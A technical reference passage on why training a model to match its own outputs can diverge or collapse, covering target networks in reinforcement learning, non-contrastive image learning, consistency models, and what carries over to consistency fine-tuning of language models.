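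The effect of a weight penalty also depends on how the model is parameterised. If we store $\theta/10$ instead of $\theta$ and multiply by 10 inside the model, the outputs are the same, but the threshold for $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 100. *R-GTD* (2026) makes this objection to weight penalties in reinforcement learning and penalises the value function instead. For language models, this is a reason to anchor clean outputs, for example with a KL penalty towards the starting model's answers. The developer then has to choose which prompts to anchor, and answers to other prompts can still drift.

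### How far this is from a real network

Strong convexity requires that moving the weights in *any* direction changes the model's predictions on the training prompts. Even in the two-weight model with one pair, raising $\theta$ by 2 and lowering $\phi$ by 1 leaves the perturbed answer unchanged, so $F_{\text{model}}$ is zero. A language model with billions of weights and a few thousand training prompts has a very large number of directions that leave its predictions unchanged. A strongly convex loss also has only one minimum, but swapping two neurons along with their connections gives different weights with exactly the same outputs.

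The usual losses on probabilities cause a further problem because their curvature has no positive lower bound. For one weight with $a = 1$, the curvature of the KL loss is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. It falls from 0.20 at $p = 0.73$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

Asadi and colleagues point out that a quadratic penalty can supply the missing curvature if the rest of the loss is convex, but for ordinary networks the rest of the loss is not convex. They list the extension to neural networks as an open question. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the difficulty by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights, so two sets of weights with the same outputs produce the same data. Van der Werf and colleagues assume contraction towards a frozen target and do not claim that it holds for arbitrary nonlinear models.

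Settai and colleagues' analysis comes closest to a real network, but their proof doesn't cover finite width, discrete training steps or sampled gradients. They also trained finite networks to predict values in two small video games. In Asterix, the error of unpenalised TD learning fell then rose, and a quadratic penalty suppressed the rise. In Breakout, training was already stable and the penalty helped less. The added noise, which the proof needs, made only a modest difference in either game. They did not estimate $\rho$ or $L_p$, so the experiments illustrate the mechanism but don't test whether $\rho\tau > L_p$ predicts which runs are stable.

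## Delayed targets in theory: periodic copies and moving averages

Instead of using an anchor, reinforcement-learning systems more often calculate the targets with an older copy of the model, which takes less compute. This copy lags behind the current model as both change.

### The target network

Deep Q-learning trains a network $Q_\theta(s,u)$ to estimate the total reward an agent can expect after taking action $u$ in state $s$. Its targets contain the network's own estimates for the next state $s'$. When Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used the method to play Atari games in 2015, they computed these targets with a second set of weights, the *target network*. Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, write the update as

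$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q_{\theta'}(s',u') - Q_\theta(s,u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,u).$$

Deep Q-learning copies $\theta$ into $\theta'$ every $M$ steps, while many later systems use the moving average with its rate $\alpha$.

For a linear model, the effect of $M$ steps towards a frozen target has an exact formula. Let $T = M_{\text{model}}^{-1}M_{\text{target}}$ be the target map from the previous section, so that the best fit to the frozen targets is $T\theta'$. Each step multiplies the distance to that best fit by $I - \eta M_{\text{model}}$. The trained weights start from $\theta'$, so one full period, ending with the copy, gives

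$$\theta \leftarrow \big[\,T + (I-\eta M_{\text{model}})^M (I - T)\,\big]\,\theta.$$

With $M = 1$ this is the live update. If the learning rate is small enough, the second term vanishes as $M$ grows, and the model comes closer to fitting each frozen target completely before the next refresh.

Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) show in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that all these updates are methods for solving the same linear system. The period changes only how the update weights its corrections. A live update moves quickly in directions of high curvature and slowly in the others, while a complete fit removes this difference in speed.

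### Three Jacobians and a bound

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, analyse periodic copying for nonlinear models too. They use three matrices of derivatives, or Jacobians:

| Jacobian | What it measures | Linear model | Growing one-weight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | Curvature of the loss while the target is frozen | $M_{\text{model}}$ | 1 |
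| $J_\delta$ | Change in the update when only the target copy moves | $M_{\text{target}}$ | 2 |
| $J_{\text{TD}} = J_\delta - H$ | Change in the update when both move together | $M_{\text{target}} - M_{\text{model}}$ | 1 |

In a nonlinear model these matrices vary with the weights, so Fellows and colleagues average them along the straight line from the current weights to a fixed point.

Two numbers summarise the worst case in the region where training takes place. Let $S$ be the largest factor by which one live step, $I + \eta J_{\text{TD}}$, can stretch an error, and let $R$ be the corresponding factor for a complete fit, $H^{-1}J_\delta$. Let $q$ be the largest value of $|1-\eta\lambda|$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $H$. The *condition function*, which they write as $C(\alpha,k)$ with $\alpha$ for the learning rate and $k$ for the period, is then

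$$C(\eta, M) = q^{M-1} S + (1 + q^{M-1})\,R.$$

After each refresh, the expected distance to the fixed point is at most $C$ times the distance before the refresh, plus a term for sampling noise. If $C < 1$, training converges to a neighbourhood of the fixed point, and a smaller learning rate can make that neighbourhood smaller.

A live step may stretch errors ($S > 1$) without ruling out convergence. If $q < 1$, a longer period brings $C$ down towards $R$, so some finite period is long enough whenever $R < 1$. For a suitably small learning rate, the bound is

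$$M > 1 + \frac{\log(1-R) - \log(S+R)}{\log(1-\eta\lambda_{\min})},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature. Fellows and colleagues illustrate the function with $\eta = 0.1$, $R = 0.85$ and $S$ up to 1.5. If the smallest curvature is 1, these values require a period of at least 28 steps. If it is 0.1, they require 275, and if it is zero, no period satisfies the bound. The many flat directions of a large network are therefore a problem for this theorem as well.

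### Why the learning rate must not shrink to zero

If the learning rate instead falls towards zero on the usual schedule for removing sampling noise, Fellows and colleagues show that stability depends only on $J_{\text{TD}}$, whatever the period. Periodic copying is therefore unstable if the live update is.

The prediction hardly moves during $M$ very small steps, so the steps all point in nearly the same direction and together amount to one live step $M$ times as long. In the growing one-weight example with $\eta = 0.001$, ten steps towards a frozen target multiply the weight by 1.00996, and a single live step with $\eta = 0.01$ multiplies it by 1.01. The delay helps only if the model makes real progress towards the old target before the target changes.

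Fellows and colleagues therefore recommend holding the learning rate constant until progress stops, then lowering it and repeating. The period still has to be long enough for each learning rate.

### Baird's example with a delay

Fellows and colleagues tested the prediction on Baird's counterexample, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99. The weights diverged with a period of 1, which is ordinary TD learning, and diverged more slowly with periods of 5 and 10. Training converged with periods of 500 or more.

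A complete fit sets all seven values to 0.99 times the old value of the seventh state, and the next refresh multiplies them all by 0.99 again. The shared weight $\theta_8$ makes the live target diverge, but it is harmless once the other weights have had time to adjust.

A consistency loss lacks two features that help here. The discount shrinks the shared value at every refresh, and the updates to the seventh state stop its value from moving while the other states' values converge to it.

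### What delay does to the earlier examples

With one weight, $T = b/a$, and a refresh multiplies the weight by

$$T + (1-\eta a^2)^M(1-T).$$

If $\eta a^2$ is below 1, this factor always lies between 1 and $T$. That leaves little for delay to do:

- If $T$ is between $-1$ and 1, complete fits converge, but so does the live update. Delay isn't needed.
- If $T$ is above 1, the factor is above 1 for every period. Delay can't help.
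- If $T$ is below $-1$, short periods converge and long ones diverge. With $a = 1$, $b = -3$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.6 for a live target, $-0.08$ for a period of 3 and $-1.09$ for a period of 7.

So with a single weight and positive curvature, if the target map contracts, the live update is already stable unless the learning rate is so high that it overshoots. With $a = 1$, $b = -0.9$ and $\eta = 1.5$, the live factor is $-1.85$, and a period of 2 changes it to $-0.43$. A lower learning rate would also prevent the overshoot.

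The next table gives long-run averages for both kinds of delay in the growing example ($a = 1$, $b = 2$), the shrinking one ($a = 2$, $b = 1$) and the circling one, all with $\eta = 0.1$.

| Target | Steps for the growing weight to double | Steps for the shrinking weight to halve | Steps for the circle's radius to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 7 | 3 | 139 |
| Copied every 10 steps | 14 | 10 | 39 |
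| Copied every 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 101 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 24 | 28 | 111 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 81 | 139 | 979 |

In the growing example, a complete fit doubles the weight, because when the perturbed answer reaches the old clean answer, the clean answer has reached twice its old value. Longer periods between copies only make the doublings less frequent. The moving average also slows the growth without stopping it, because the combined update for $\theta$ and $\theta'$ has an eigenvalue above 1 for every positive $\alpha$.

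Delay slows the shrinking example in the same way. This would be a drawback in reinforcement learning, where the weight is moving toward its correct value of zero. But in consistency training, zero is the collapsed model, so a slow target copy gives the developer more time to notice the collapse and stop training.

Delay can make the circling example worse. A live target changes direction at every step, so the weights stay close to the circle. With a frozen target, they move in a straight line along the tangent. Fitting that target completely moves them one radius along the tangent, which multiplies their distance from the origin by $\sqrt2$. With a copy every 10 steps, the weights cover about two thirds of that distance before each turn, and the radius doubles in 39 steps instead of the 139 it takes with a live target. No copying period or positive $\alpha$ makes this example converge.

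The two kinds of delay can also give opposite results. With $a = 1$ and $b = -3$, copying every 7 steps diverges, but a moving average converges for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A very slow moving average converges if every eigenvalue of $T$ has a real part below 1, whereas repeated complete fits converge only if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1.

*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) relates the stability of delayed targets to that of the two extremes, live updates and complete fits. In Q-learning, the best action can change as the weights change, and the update then uses a different matrix. Lee measures stability by the joint spectral radius, the fastest growth that any sequence of these matrices could produce. If complete fits are stable by this measure, so are all sufficiently long periods and all sufficiently slow moving averages, given a small enough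 learning rate. If complete fits are unstable, long periods are too, even if the live update is stable. Intermediate periods may be stable or unstable regardless of whether live updates and complete fits are stable. Instability by this measure means only that some sequence of matrices produces growth, so a particular run may still converge.

*Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) proposes another rule, which averages the updates for all periods, with less weight on longer periods. This rule can't make the growing example converge either, because every factor it averages is above 1.

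### An example that delay does rescue

Delay can determine whether training converges when a model has several weights that learn at different speeds. Suppose one clean prompt has two perturbed versions, each with a different user's opinion. The log-odds of the right answer are $2\theta_1$ with the first opinion, $\theta_2$ with the second, and $4\theta_1 - \theta_2$ on the clean prompt. If the weights start at $\theta_1 = 0.5$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, the log-odds are 2 on the clean prompt, 1 with the first opinion, and 0 with the second.

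With a live target and $\eta = 0.1$, the gaps between the clean answer and the two perturbed ones grow by 20% per step. The first perturbed answer closes its distance to the target four times as fast as the second. As the first rises, it pulls the clean answer up through the term $4\theta_1$. The term $-\theta_2$ would pull the clean answer down, but $\theta_2$ moves too slowly to offset the rise. If the target stays frozen for long enough, both perturbed answers reach it and their effects on the clean answer cancel.

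| Target | Factor on the gaps per refresh | Where all three answers end |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 1.2 | They grow without limit |
| Copied every 6 steps | 1.02 | They grow without limit |
| Copied every 7 steps | 0.93 | 14.6 |
| Copied every 10 steps | 0.69 | 4.22 |
| Copied every 50 steps | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| Complete fit | 0 | 2.00 |

A moving average converges here if $\alpha$ is below 1/6. The three answers end at 5.75 when $\alpha = 0.1$, 3.07 when $\alpha = 0.05$ and 2.16 when $\alpha = 0.01$.

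In this example, lowering the learning rate can also stop training from converging. At $\eta = 0.01$, the shortest period that converges is 62 steps instead of 7. If a developer copies every 10 steps and a schedule lowers the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01, any remaining gap starts to grow again by 14% per refresh. For the moving average, the limit on $\alpha$ is $2\eta/(1+2\eta)$, so $\alpha$ has to fall roughly in proportion to the learning rate.

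### Path and destination

Fellows and colleagues conclude that target networks can break the deadly triad. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, argues the opposite, that a target network makes training steadier but does not change the solution it converges to. Kang proves that if each round fits the frozen targets completely, the method is the same as fitted value iteration, which alternates between computing targets and solving a regression. Any limit is then a fixed point of that procedure, and it equals the true values only if the model can represent them and the fixed point is unique.

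Kang also gives a one-weight example that diverges even with a target network. It resembles the two-state example of Asadi and colleagues, with 99% of the updates going to the first state. Each complete fit to the frozen target multiplies the weight by 1.94.

The two views differ over the assumption that the target map is a contraction near the fixed point ($R < 1$). Fellows and colleagues assume this for their convergence result, and Kang points out that nothing guarantees it when the data are off-policy. Where it holds, the two accounts are compatible. Fellows and colleagues claim only that delay lets training reach a fixed point from which it would diverge with a live target, not that delay changes the fixed points.

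They do claim, however, that a developer can always obtain the contraction by adding terms to the update. Let $\delta(\theta,\theta')$ be the ordinary update direction. Their version is

$$\mu\,\delta(\theta,\theta') + (1-\mu)\big[\delta(\theta',\theta) - \kappa(\theta-\theta')\big],$$

where $\mu$ and $\kappa$ are settings to tune. It equals the ordinary update when $\theta = \theta'$, so the fixed points stay the same. With such terms, they write, tuning the learning rate and the period is enough "regardless of the MDP, sampling regime, or function approximator" (an MDP is the formal description of the agent's environment).

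The growing one-weight example contradicts this. The added terms change $H$ and $J_\delta$ by the same amount, so $J_\delta - H$ remains 1 and a complete fit multiplies the weight by $1 + 1/H$. This factor is above 1 whenever the curvature $H$ is positive. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 10$, for example, it falls from 2 to 1.22. Its magnitude is below 1 only if $H$ is less than $-0.5$, but then the curvature is negative and the steps move away from the best fit. The convergence theorem requires both a contracting target map and positive curvature, and no settings provide both here.

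With a consistency loss, delaying the target can change the final answer. Kang's statement describes a problem whose rewards and discount determine the answer, and van der Werf and colleagues show that under their contraction condition the fixed point does not depend on the period. A consistency loss, however, usually has many fixed points. In the example with two opinions, the final answer ranged from 14.6 to 2.00 depending on the period, and slower copying kept it closer to the starting model's clean answer.

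A delayed target does not always change the limit, though. In the two-weight model with $c = 2$, repeated complete fits bring both answers to 2.67, just as a live target does.

### Spare weights and extra terms

In *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (2024), Che, Xiao and colleagues study linear models that have a target network and more weights than they need to fit the data. They prove that these models converge under a weaker condition than before in certain cases, and that neither the target network nor the extra weights alone can guarantee this. The condition holds when the updates cover every state and action, or when the data consist of complete episodes. In a more sweeping conference version of the abstract, they say that the combination can eliminate the deadly triad, and they report convergence on Baird's counterexample.

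Ordinary consistency training doesn't meet this coverage condition, because it uses the clean prompts to supply targets but doesn't train the model on them. A developer could add the missing updates by also training the model to match the target copy's answer on the clean prompt. This extra term resists changes to the clean answer between refreshes if the target is delayed, but it has no effect if the target is live, because the prediction and the target are then always equal.

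In the two-weight model with $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and a weak cue weight, $c = 0.5$, the answers diverge with a live target without the extra term, and each complete fit widens the gap by 60%. With the term, a complete fit reaches $\theta = 1$ and $\phi = 2$, where both answers are 2, and stays there. Gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ converges if the period is at least 9 steps. With a period of 50 steps, both answers end at 2.27. The spare weight $\phi$ is essential because without it the model can't fit both targets at once, and each complete fit multiplies $\theta$ by 1.2.

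But spare weights do not always help. Wu and colleagues prove that when a linear model's features are redundant, taking more steps towards the same target can make training diverge unless the learning rate is lower. They suggest that deep Q-learning may have this problem when its internal features are poor. Fine-tuning a language model has many redundant directions, so neither result shows whether a longer period between target updates would stabilise it.

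Other methods add a penalty. Fellows and colleagues object that the weight penalty in the 2021 proof by Zhang and colleagues moves the fixed point. *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (Piché, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a target network already acts as a hidden penalty that is hard to adjust and not convex. Piché and colleagues replace it with an explicit convex penalty on the function the network computes, and report faster learning and better performance.

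### The price of waiting

If the live update is already stable, delay mainly slows learning. In the analysis by van der Werf and colleagues, a longer period between refreshes brings each refresh closer to the fixed point, but each refresh uses more data. In their two-state simulation, periods of 2, 3 and 5 made slightly less progress per sample than a period of 1. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) reports tests with neural networks that refreshed the target every 4, 64 or 256 updates. Q-learning performed well on these tasks without a target network, and adding one made it worse.

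Lee and He tested delayed targets on a ten-state problem with on-policy data. The moving-average version learned more slowly than ordinary TD learning at first, but later converged faster and varied less between runs. Periodic copying sometimes fluctuated when every period used the same learning-rate schedule, so Lee and He lowered the rates from one period to the next.

They also prove a bound for periodic copying when each fit is incomplete. If every round leaves a fitting error of the same size, each later round multiplies that error's effect by the discount $\gamma$, so the total effect is at most proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For a discount of 0.99, that is 100 times the effect of one round. Without a discount, the sum grows with the number of refreshes, so the bound no longer limits how far small fitting errors can move the answers.

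## Image and generative models: why matching oneself often does not collapse

In the linear examples, a consistency loss with a live target usually leads to growth, collapse, or an answer that depends on where training began. Yet researchers have trained image networks on live and delayed targets for years, often from random weights, and many of these networks learn well. Something must prevent those outcomes in image networks, and language models don't always have it.

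### Labels as the anchor

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Its best-known methods add a consistency loss on the unlabelled examples to the ordinary loss on the labelled ones.

Virtual adversarial training, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues published in 2017, searches for the small change to an input that most alters the model's output. It then trains the model's output on the changed input to match its current output on the original, so the target is live. Mean Teacher, by Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola (also 2017), uses a delayed target from a moving average of the model's weights. Unsupervised data augmentation, which Qizhe Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses a live target, with a stop-gradient. For text, it paraphrases the input by translating it into another language and back. With 20 labelled film reviews,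 their classifier had an error rate of 4.2% in telling positive reviews from negative ones.

A constant classifier would satisfy the consistency loss in all three methods, but it would misclassify many of the labelled examples. The labels also determine which answer the two inputs converge to. In the two-weight model with $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 2$, both answers went to $-2.67$ from a start at $\theta = -1$, which strengthened a mistake. If we add a squared loss that pulls the clean answer towards 3, both answers end at 3 from the same start, however small the weight on that loss.

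### No labels, and a constant solution

Two methods from 2020, BYOL ("bootstrap your own latent") and SimSiam, did without the labels. Both take two random views of an image, such as different crops, and train the network to give them matching output vectors. BYOL uses a delayed target and SimSiam a live one. Neither compares different images with each other, so a network that gave every image the same vector would achieve the lowest possible loss. Yet both methods learn features from which a linear classifier can recognise objects.

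They share an extra component, the *predictor head*, a small network that sits on top of the main network (the *encoder*) on one side only. It takes the output for one view and is trained to predict the target copy's output for the other. Developers discard it after training.

Chen and He, who designed SimSiam, removed or changed its parts one at a time. The accuracies below are for a linear classifier trained on the finished encoder's features. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy.

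| Change to SimSiam | Accuracy (%) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | Outputs stayed spread out |
| No stop-gradient | 0.1 | Collapse, with the loss at its minimum |
| No predictor | 0.1 | Collapse |
| Predictor frozen at random weights | 1.5 | Loss stayed high, no collapse |
| Predictor's learning rate never lowered | 68.1 | Slightly better |
| No batch normalisation in the added layers | 34.6 | Poor learning, no collapse |
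| Batch normalisation on the predictor's output | Not given | Loss oscillated |

With SimSiam's two-way loss, removing the predictor restores the full gradient despite the stop-gradient. But the one-way version also failed without a predictor, so this can't fully explain the failure.

### One weight and a predictor

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explained most of this behaviour with linear networks. Their analysis reduces to a model with two numbers. Let each view be a single number, the sum of a part that both views share (with variance 1) and independent noise (with variance $\sigma^2$). The encoder multiplies it by $\theta$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. With a live target and half the squared distance as the loss, the average updates are

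$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\theta\,p\,\big[1-(1+\sigma^2)p\big], \qquad p \leftarrow p + \eta_p\,\theta^2\,\big[1-(1+\sigma^2)p\big],$$

where $\eta_p$ is the predictor's own learning rate. Without noise, the first update is the familiar live update of the one-weight model, with $a = p$ and $b = 1$. The predictor therefore controls whether the encoder's weight grows or shrinks.

Both brackets are zero at $p = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which gives the best prediction of one noisy view from the other. Once $p$ reaches this value, $\theta$ stops changing, whatever value $\theta$ has. Without a predictor, $p$ is fixed at 1, and each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta\sigma^2$, so $\theta$ shrinks to zero.

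Here are the end points for $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and small steps, starting from $\theta = 1$ and $p = 0.5$:

| Version | Final $p$ | Final $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor and stop-gradient, $\eta_p = \eta$ | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| The same with $\eta_p = 10\eta$ | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Predictor set to its best value at every step | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| No predictor | – | 0 |
| No stop-gradient | – | 0 |
| Predictor frozen at 0.5 | 0.50 | Grows without limit |
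| Weight decay of 0.1 on both | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Weight decay of 0.3 on both | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the loss *rises* from 0.28 to 0.31. A collapsed model would have the lowest possible loss, and the run ends well because training does not minimise that loss.

The predictor's learning rate matters because $\theta^2 - (\eta/\eta_p)\,p^2$ stays constant when there is no weight decay. Suppose training starts at $\theta = 0.5$ and $p = 1.2$. The predictor is too large, so it shrinks the encoder. At equal learning rates, the encoder reaches zero before the predictor falls to 0.8. If the predictor learns ten times as fast, it reaches 0.8 first, and $\theta$ settles at 0.41.

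BYOL's history fits this account. Its developers first reported 0.3% accuracy without the moving average, and later 66.9% after raising the predictor's learning rate tenfold. But a predictor can also learn too fast. An encoder grows only while its predictor has not yet reached its optimum, so if the predictor is always optimal, $\theta$ stays where it started. When Tian and colleagues recomputed the optimal linear predictor for every batch, accuracy on the STL-10 image set was 41%, compared with about 75% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent.

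With a predictor, moderate weight decay doesn't cause collapse, whereas any amount did in the live consistency loss without one. With a decay of 0.1, the predictor settles a little below 0.8, where the consistency update makes the encoder grow exactly as fast as the decay shrinks it. The growth rate $p\,[1-(1+\sigma^2)p]$ never exceeds 0.2, so any stronger decay shrinks the encoder to zero. Moderate decay also erases the influence of the starting weights and keeps the encoder and predictor equally large, so what the predictor learns isn't lost when developers discard the predictor. Removing decay lowered BYOL's accuracy on STL-10 from 74.5% to 70.6%.

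### From one weight to real networks

Tian and colleagues show that each of a network's many output directions follows the equations above once the predictor's main directions line up with the encoder's. Their proof assumes equal variance in every input direction, a target copy proportional to the encoder, and a symmetric predictor matrix.

Forcing the predictor to be symmetric, as the theory assumes, cut accuracy on STL-10 from 73% to 37% when the target was live, but did no harm when the target was a moving average. Making the predictor learn faster repaired the live run, as the theory predicts. The theory also suggested a predictor that needs no training, whose strength in each direction is the square root of the output's variance there. On ImageNet this predictor reached 72.4%, level with BYOL's two-layer predictor (72.5%) and ahead of a trained linear one (69.9%).

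*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) offers a rival explanation, based on the average output over all images, which is what remains when a network collapses. Part of SimSiam's gradient acts against this average. The model also avoided collapse with only the rest of the gradient, so that part isn't the only protection.

Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, dropped several of the assumptions. They prove that neither the stop-gradient nor the moving-average procedure minimises any smooth function in general, which BYOL's developers had only conjectured. For linear networks with weight decay, they prove that training with the full gradient always ends in collapse. They also prove that the useful end points of the other two procedures are generally stable in these networks, so a run that comes close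 to one will stay near it.

A run may not reach a useful end point even if that end point is stable. In 10,000 simulated runs with a one-dimensional input, 92.8% of those with a moving average and 82.0% of those with a live target reached one. The rest collapsed to zero.

In their experiment with a real video model, the networks avoided collapse, but the weights never settled over 300,000 steps at a constant learning rate, with either a moving-average target or a live one. The loss reached its lowest value early and then rose. Accuracy at classifying actions improved at first, then levelled off with the moving-average target and declined with the live one, so the live run's final model was worse than its earlier best.

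### Predicting one's own next state

Reinforcement-learning agents can learn features in much the same way. In *self-predictive learning*, an agent represents each state $s$ as a short vector $\varphi(s)$ and trains a matrix $P$ to predict the next state's vector. Unlike a TD target, this target includes no reward, so the agent can again reach a perfect loss by giving every state the same vector.

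Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such training can't collapse in an idealised case. A table $\Phi$ stores the vectors, one row per state, the target has a stop-gradient, and $P$ is always the best predictor for the current vectors. Let $\delta = P^\top\varphi(s) - \varphi(s')$ be the prediction error. For the best $P$, the error has no correlation with the input that a linear predictor could still use:

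$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(s)\,\delta^\top\big] = 0.$$

A small step changes $\Phi^\top\Phi$ by an amount proportional to this same average (multiplied by $P^\top$, plus the transpose), so $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stays constant. The columns of $\Phi$ therefore keep their lengths and the angles between them, so they can rotate together but can't shrink to zero or merge. This extends the $\theta = 1.00$ row in the table above to many directions. A perfect predictor stops both growth and shrinkage, and the model learns a rotation.

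In 100 randomly generated environments, the columns began to merge when the researchers let the gradient through the target or added noise to the predictor.

The rotation tends to be useful. If transitions between any two states are equally likely in both directions, it moves towards the patterns that best describe how the states follow one another, although it can get stuck before reaching them. The guarantee stops all the columns from becoming the same, but one of them may still become constant across states.

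### The other "consistency training"

In image generation, "consistency training" means something else. A diffusion model turns noise into an image over many small steps, and a *consistency model* learns to do this in one step. During training, its output for a noisy image has to match its own output for a slightly less noisy version of the same image. The output for the less noisy version is the target, and a stop-gradient is applied to it.

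These models' loss resembles the one in this reference, but they have a protection that prompts lack. At the lowest noise level, the architecture forces the output to equal the input, so the model cannot produce a constant output. The last target in the chain is therefore a real image, and correct information can spread from there to higher noise levels, much as rewards spread back through the states in TD learning.

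The first consistency models took their targets from a moving average of the weights. Song and Dhariwal (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, dropped it, and their reason is easiest to see in their own one-parameter example. Every image in the data is the same number $\xi$, and the model has one weight $\theta$, which should equal $\xi$. The difference between prediction and target is

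$$a(\theta - \xi) - b(\theta' - \xi),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the two noise levels, and $a$ is slightly larger than $b$. This is the shrinking case of the one-weight model, except that the quantity that shrinks is the *error* $\theta - \xi$.

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.49$, a live target gives a difference of $0.01\,(\theta - \xi)$, which is small but points in the right direction. If the target copy lags behind, the difference also contains $0.49\,(\theta - \theta')$, which doesn't involve the data. As the two noise levels move closer together, the useful term vanishes and the lag term remains, so in the limit the loss only trains the model to copy its older self. Multiplying the loss to make up for the weak signal doesn't help, because it scales the lag term by the same factor.

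On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, removing the moving average clearly improved the generated images. Together with several other changes, it brought the one-step Fréchet inception distance (FID) to 2.51, about 3.5 times better than earlier consistency training. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Song and Dhariwal restrict the argument against the moving average to training directly from data, and allow one when a finished diffusion model guides the training. The argument is also no reason to avoid delayed targets for prompts, because a pure consistency loss on prompts has no signal from data for the lag to outweigh.

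### Degenerate solutions in flow maps

Newer models of this type learn a *flow map*, which can jump between any two points on the path from noise to image. *Stabilizing Consistency Training* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines why these models are hard to train from scratch.

One cause is the problem that gave Baird's method values of ¾ and ¼. The correct path from a noisy image follows the average direction towards all the clean images that could have produced it, but each training example supplies only one of those images. If the gradient flows through the whole loss, the variation between examples biases the result, and training converges to a degenerate map. With a stop-gradient, this variation averages out and the correct map is a fixed point. But it averages out fully only over many examples. In a toy problem, cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 pushed training towards the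 degenerate solution.

Being a fixed point doesn't make the correct map attractive. Kim and colleagues find that the loss lacks the curvature needed to guarantee convergence, and suggest that this is why some models get worse if training continues: they drift away from a good solution towards a bad one nearby. The starting weights then matter a great deal. They trained one published consistency model from four different starts:

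| Starting model | FID of the starting model | FID after consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| The one its developers used | 1.21 | 2.52 |
| LightningDiT | 2.17 | 9.59 |
| The researchers' own flow model | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Random weights | – | 419.60 |

A trained start made the difference between success and failure, but the quality of the starting model didn't predict the outcome reliably.

The remedy trains the map on real data at the same time and replaces the single example with the direction the model has already learned. The full recipe improved the FID from 120.5 to 15.2 for models trained from random weights. Self-distillation does not explain all of this improvement, because switching to it without the accompanying guidance technique worsened the score from 69.2 to 116.4.

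Two later papers report more favourable results on convergence. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, prove that the correct map is the only fixed point of several such losses, and that training reaches it even though the update is not the gradient of any objective. For one family of losses, a partly trained model acts as if it followed the correct path up to a certain time and then applied the untrained model for the rest of the jump. That time moves towards the end of the path as training continues.

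The proof assumes that each input's output can change independently, in infinitely small steps. Independent outputs also made live targets harmless in the example of a model that stores its answers in a table. The failures Kim and colleagues report come from networks with shared weights and finite batches, so they don't contradict the proof.

*On the Stability and Convergence of Flow Map Training* (Nath, Stanic and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for infinitely small steps, then shows that ordinary steps can diverge. The target contains the slope of the network's output, and even a tiny ripple in that output can have a steep slope. Dividing the loss by a measure of its own size keeps each update bounded. With suitable weights, training then provably comes close to the correct map, though not exactly to it.

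### Doing without the stop-gradient

The stop-gradient is optional if something else rules out the constant solution. *How to build a consistency model* (2025) adds a loss on real data to the self-distillation loss and proves that the correct flow map is the unique minimum of the sum, a result that does not require a stop-gradient.

In practice, however, it still tends to help. Shen and colleagues compared versions of these losses on CIFAR-10, all with the data loss included:

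| Loss | Stop-gradient | FID, 1 step | FID, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eulerian (varies the start of the jump) | None | 34.3 | 4.9 |
| Eulerian | On the whole target | 25.4 | 2.8 |
| Lagrangian (varies the end of the jump) | None | 291.9 | 3.2 |
| Lagrangian | On the whole target | 47.6 | 2.7 |

The runs without a stop-gradient produced good 100-step images, so they didn't collapse, but one of them failed badly at single-step generation. In *FlowMap-OPD* (2026), which distils trained models into few-step generators, removing the stop-gradient made training diverge and raised the FID from 18.2 to 82.3. *Generalised Flow Maps for Few-Step Generative Modelling on Riemannian Manifolds* (2025) describes a likely reason. Without a stop-gradient, the well-trained part of the model can move towards the untrained part, just as a clean answer can move towards the biased one.

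For image features, *LeJEPA* (2025) prevents collapse with an explicit penalty that keeps the outputs spread out across images. This made both the predictor and the separate teacher unnecessary, though removing them without the penalty still reduced accuracy to chance. A teacher slightly improved some models, so it seems to be useful beyond preventing collapse.

### What carries over to a language model

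Consistency fine-tuning of a language model normally has no predictor head, and adding one would defeat its purpose. In the one-weight model with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, a predictor on the perturbed side would learn $p = 2$, and the loss would fall to zero while the bias remained. Once the developer discarded the predictor, the user's opinion would still halve the log-odds. Image researchers can accept this mismatch because they want useful features and don't need identical outputs for two views, but a developer using consistency fine-tuning wants identical answers.

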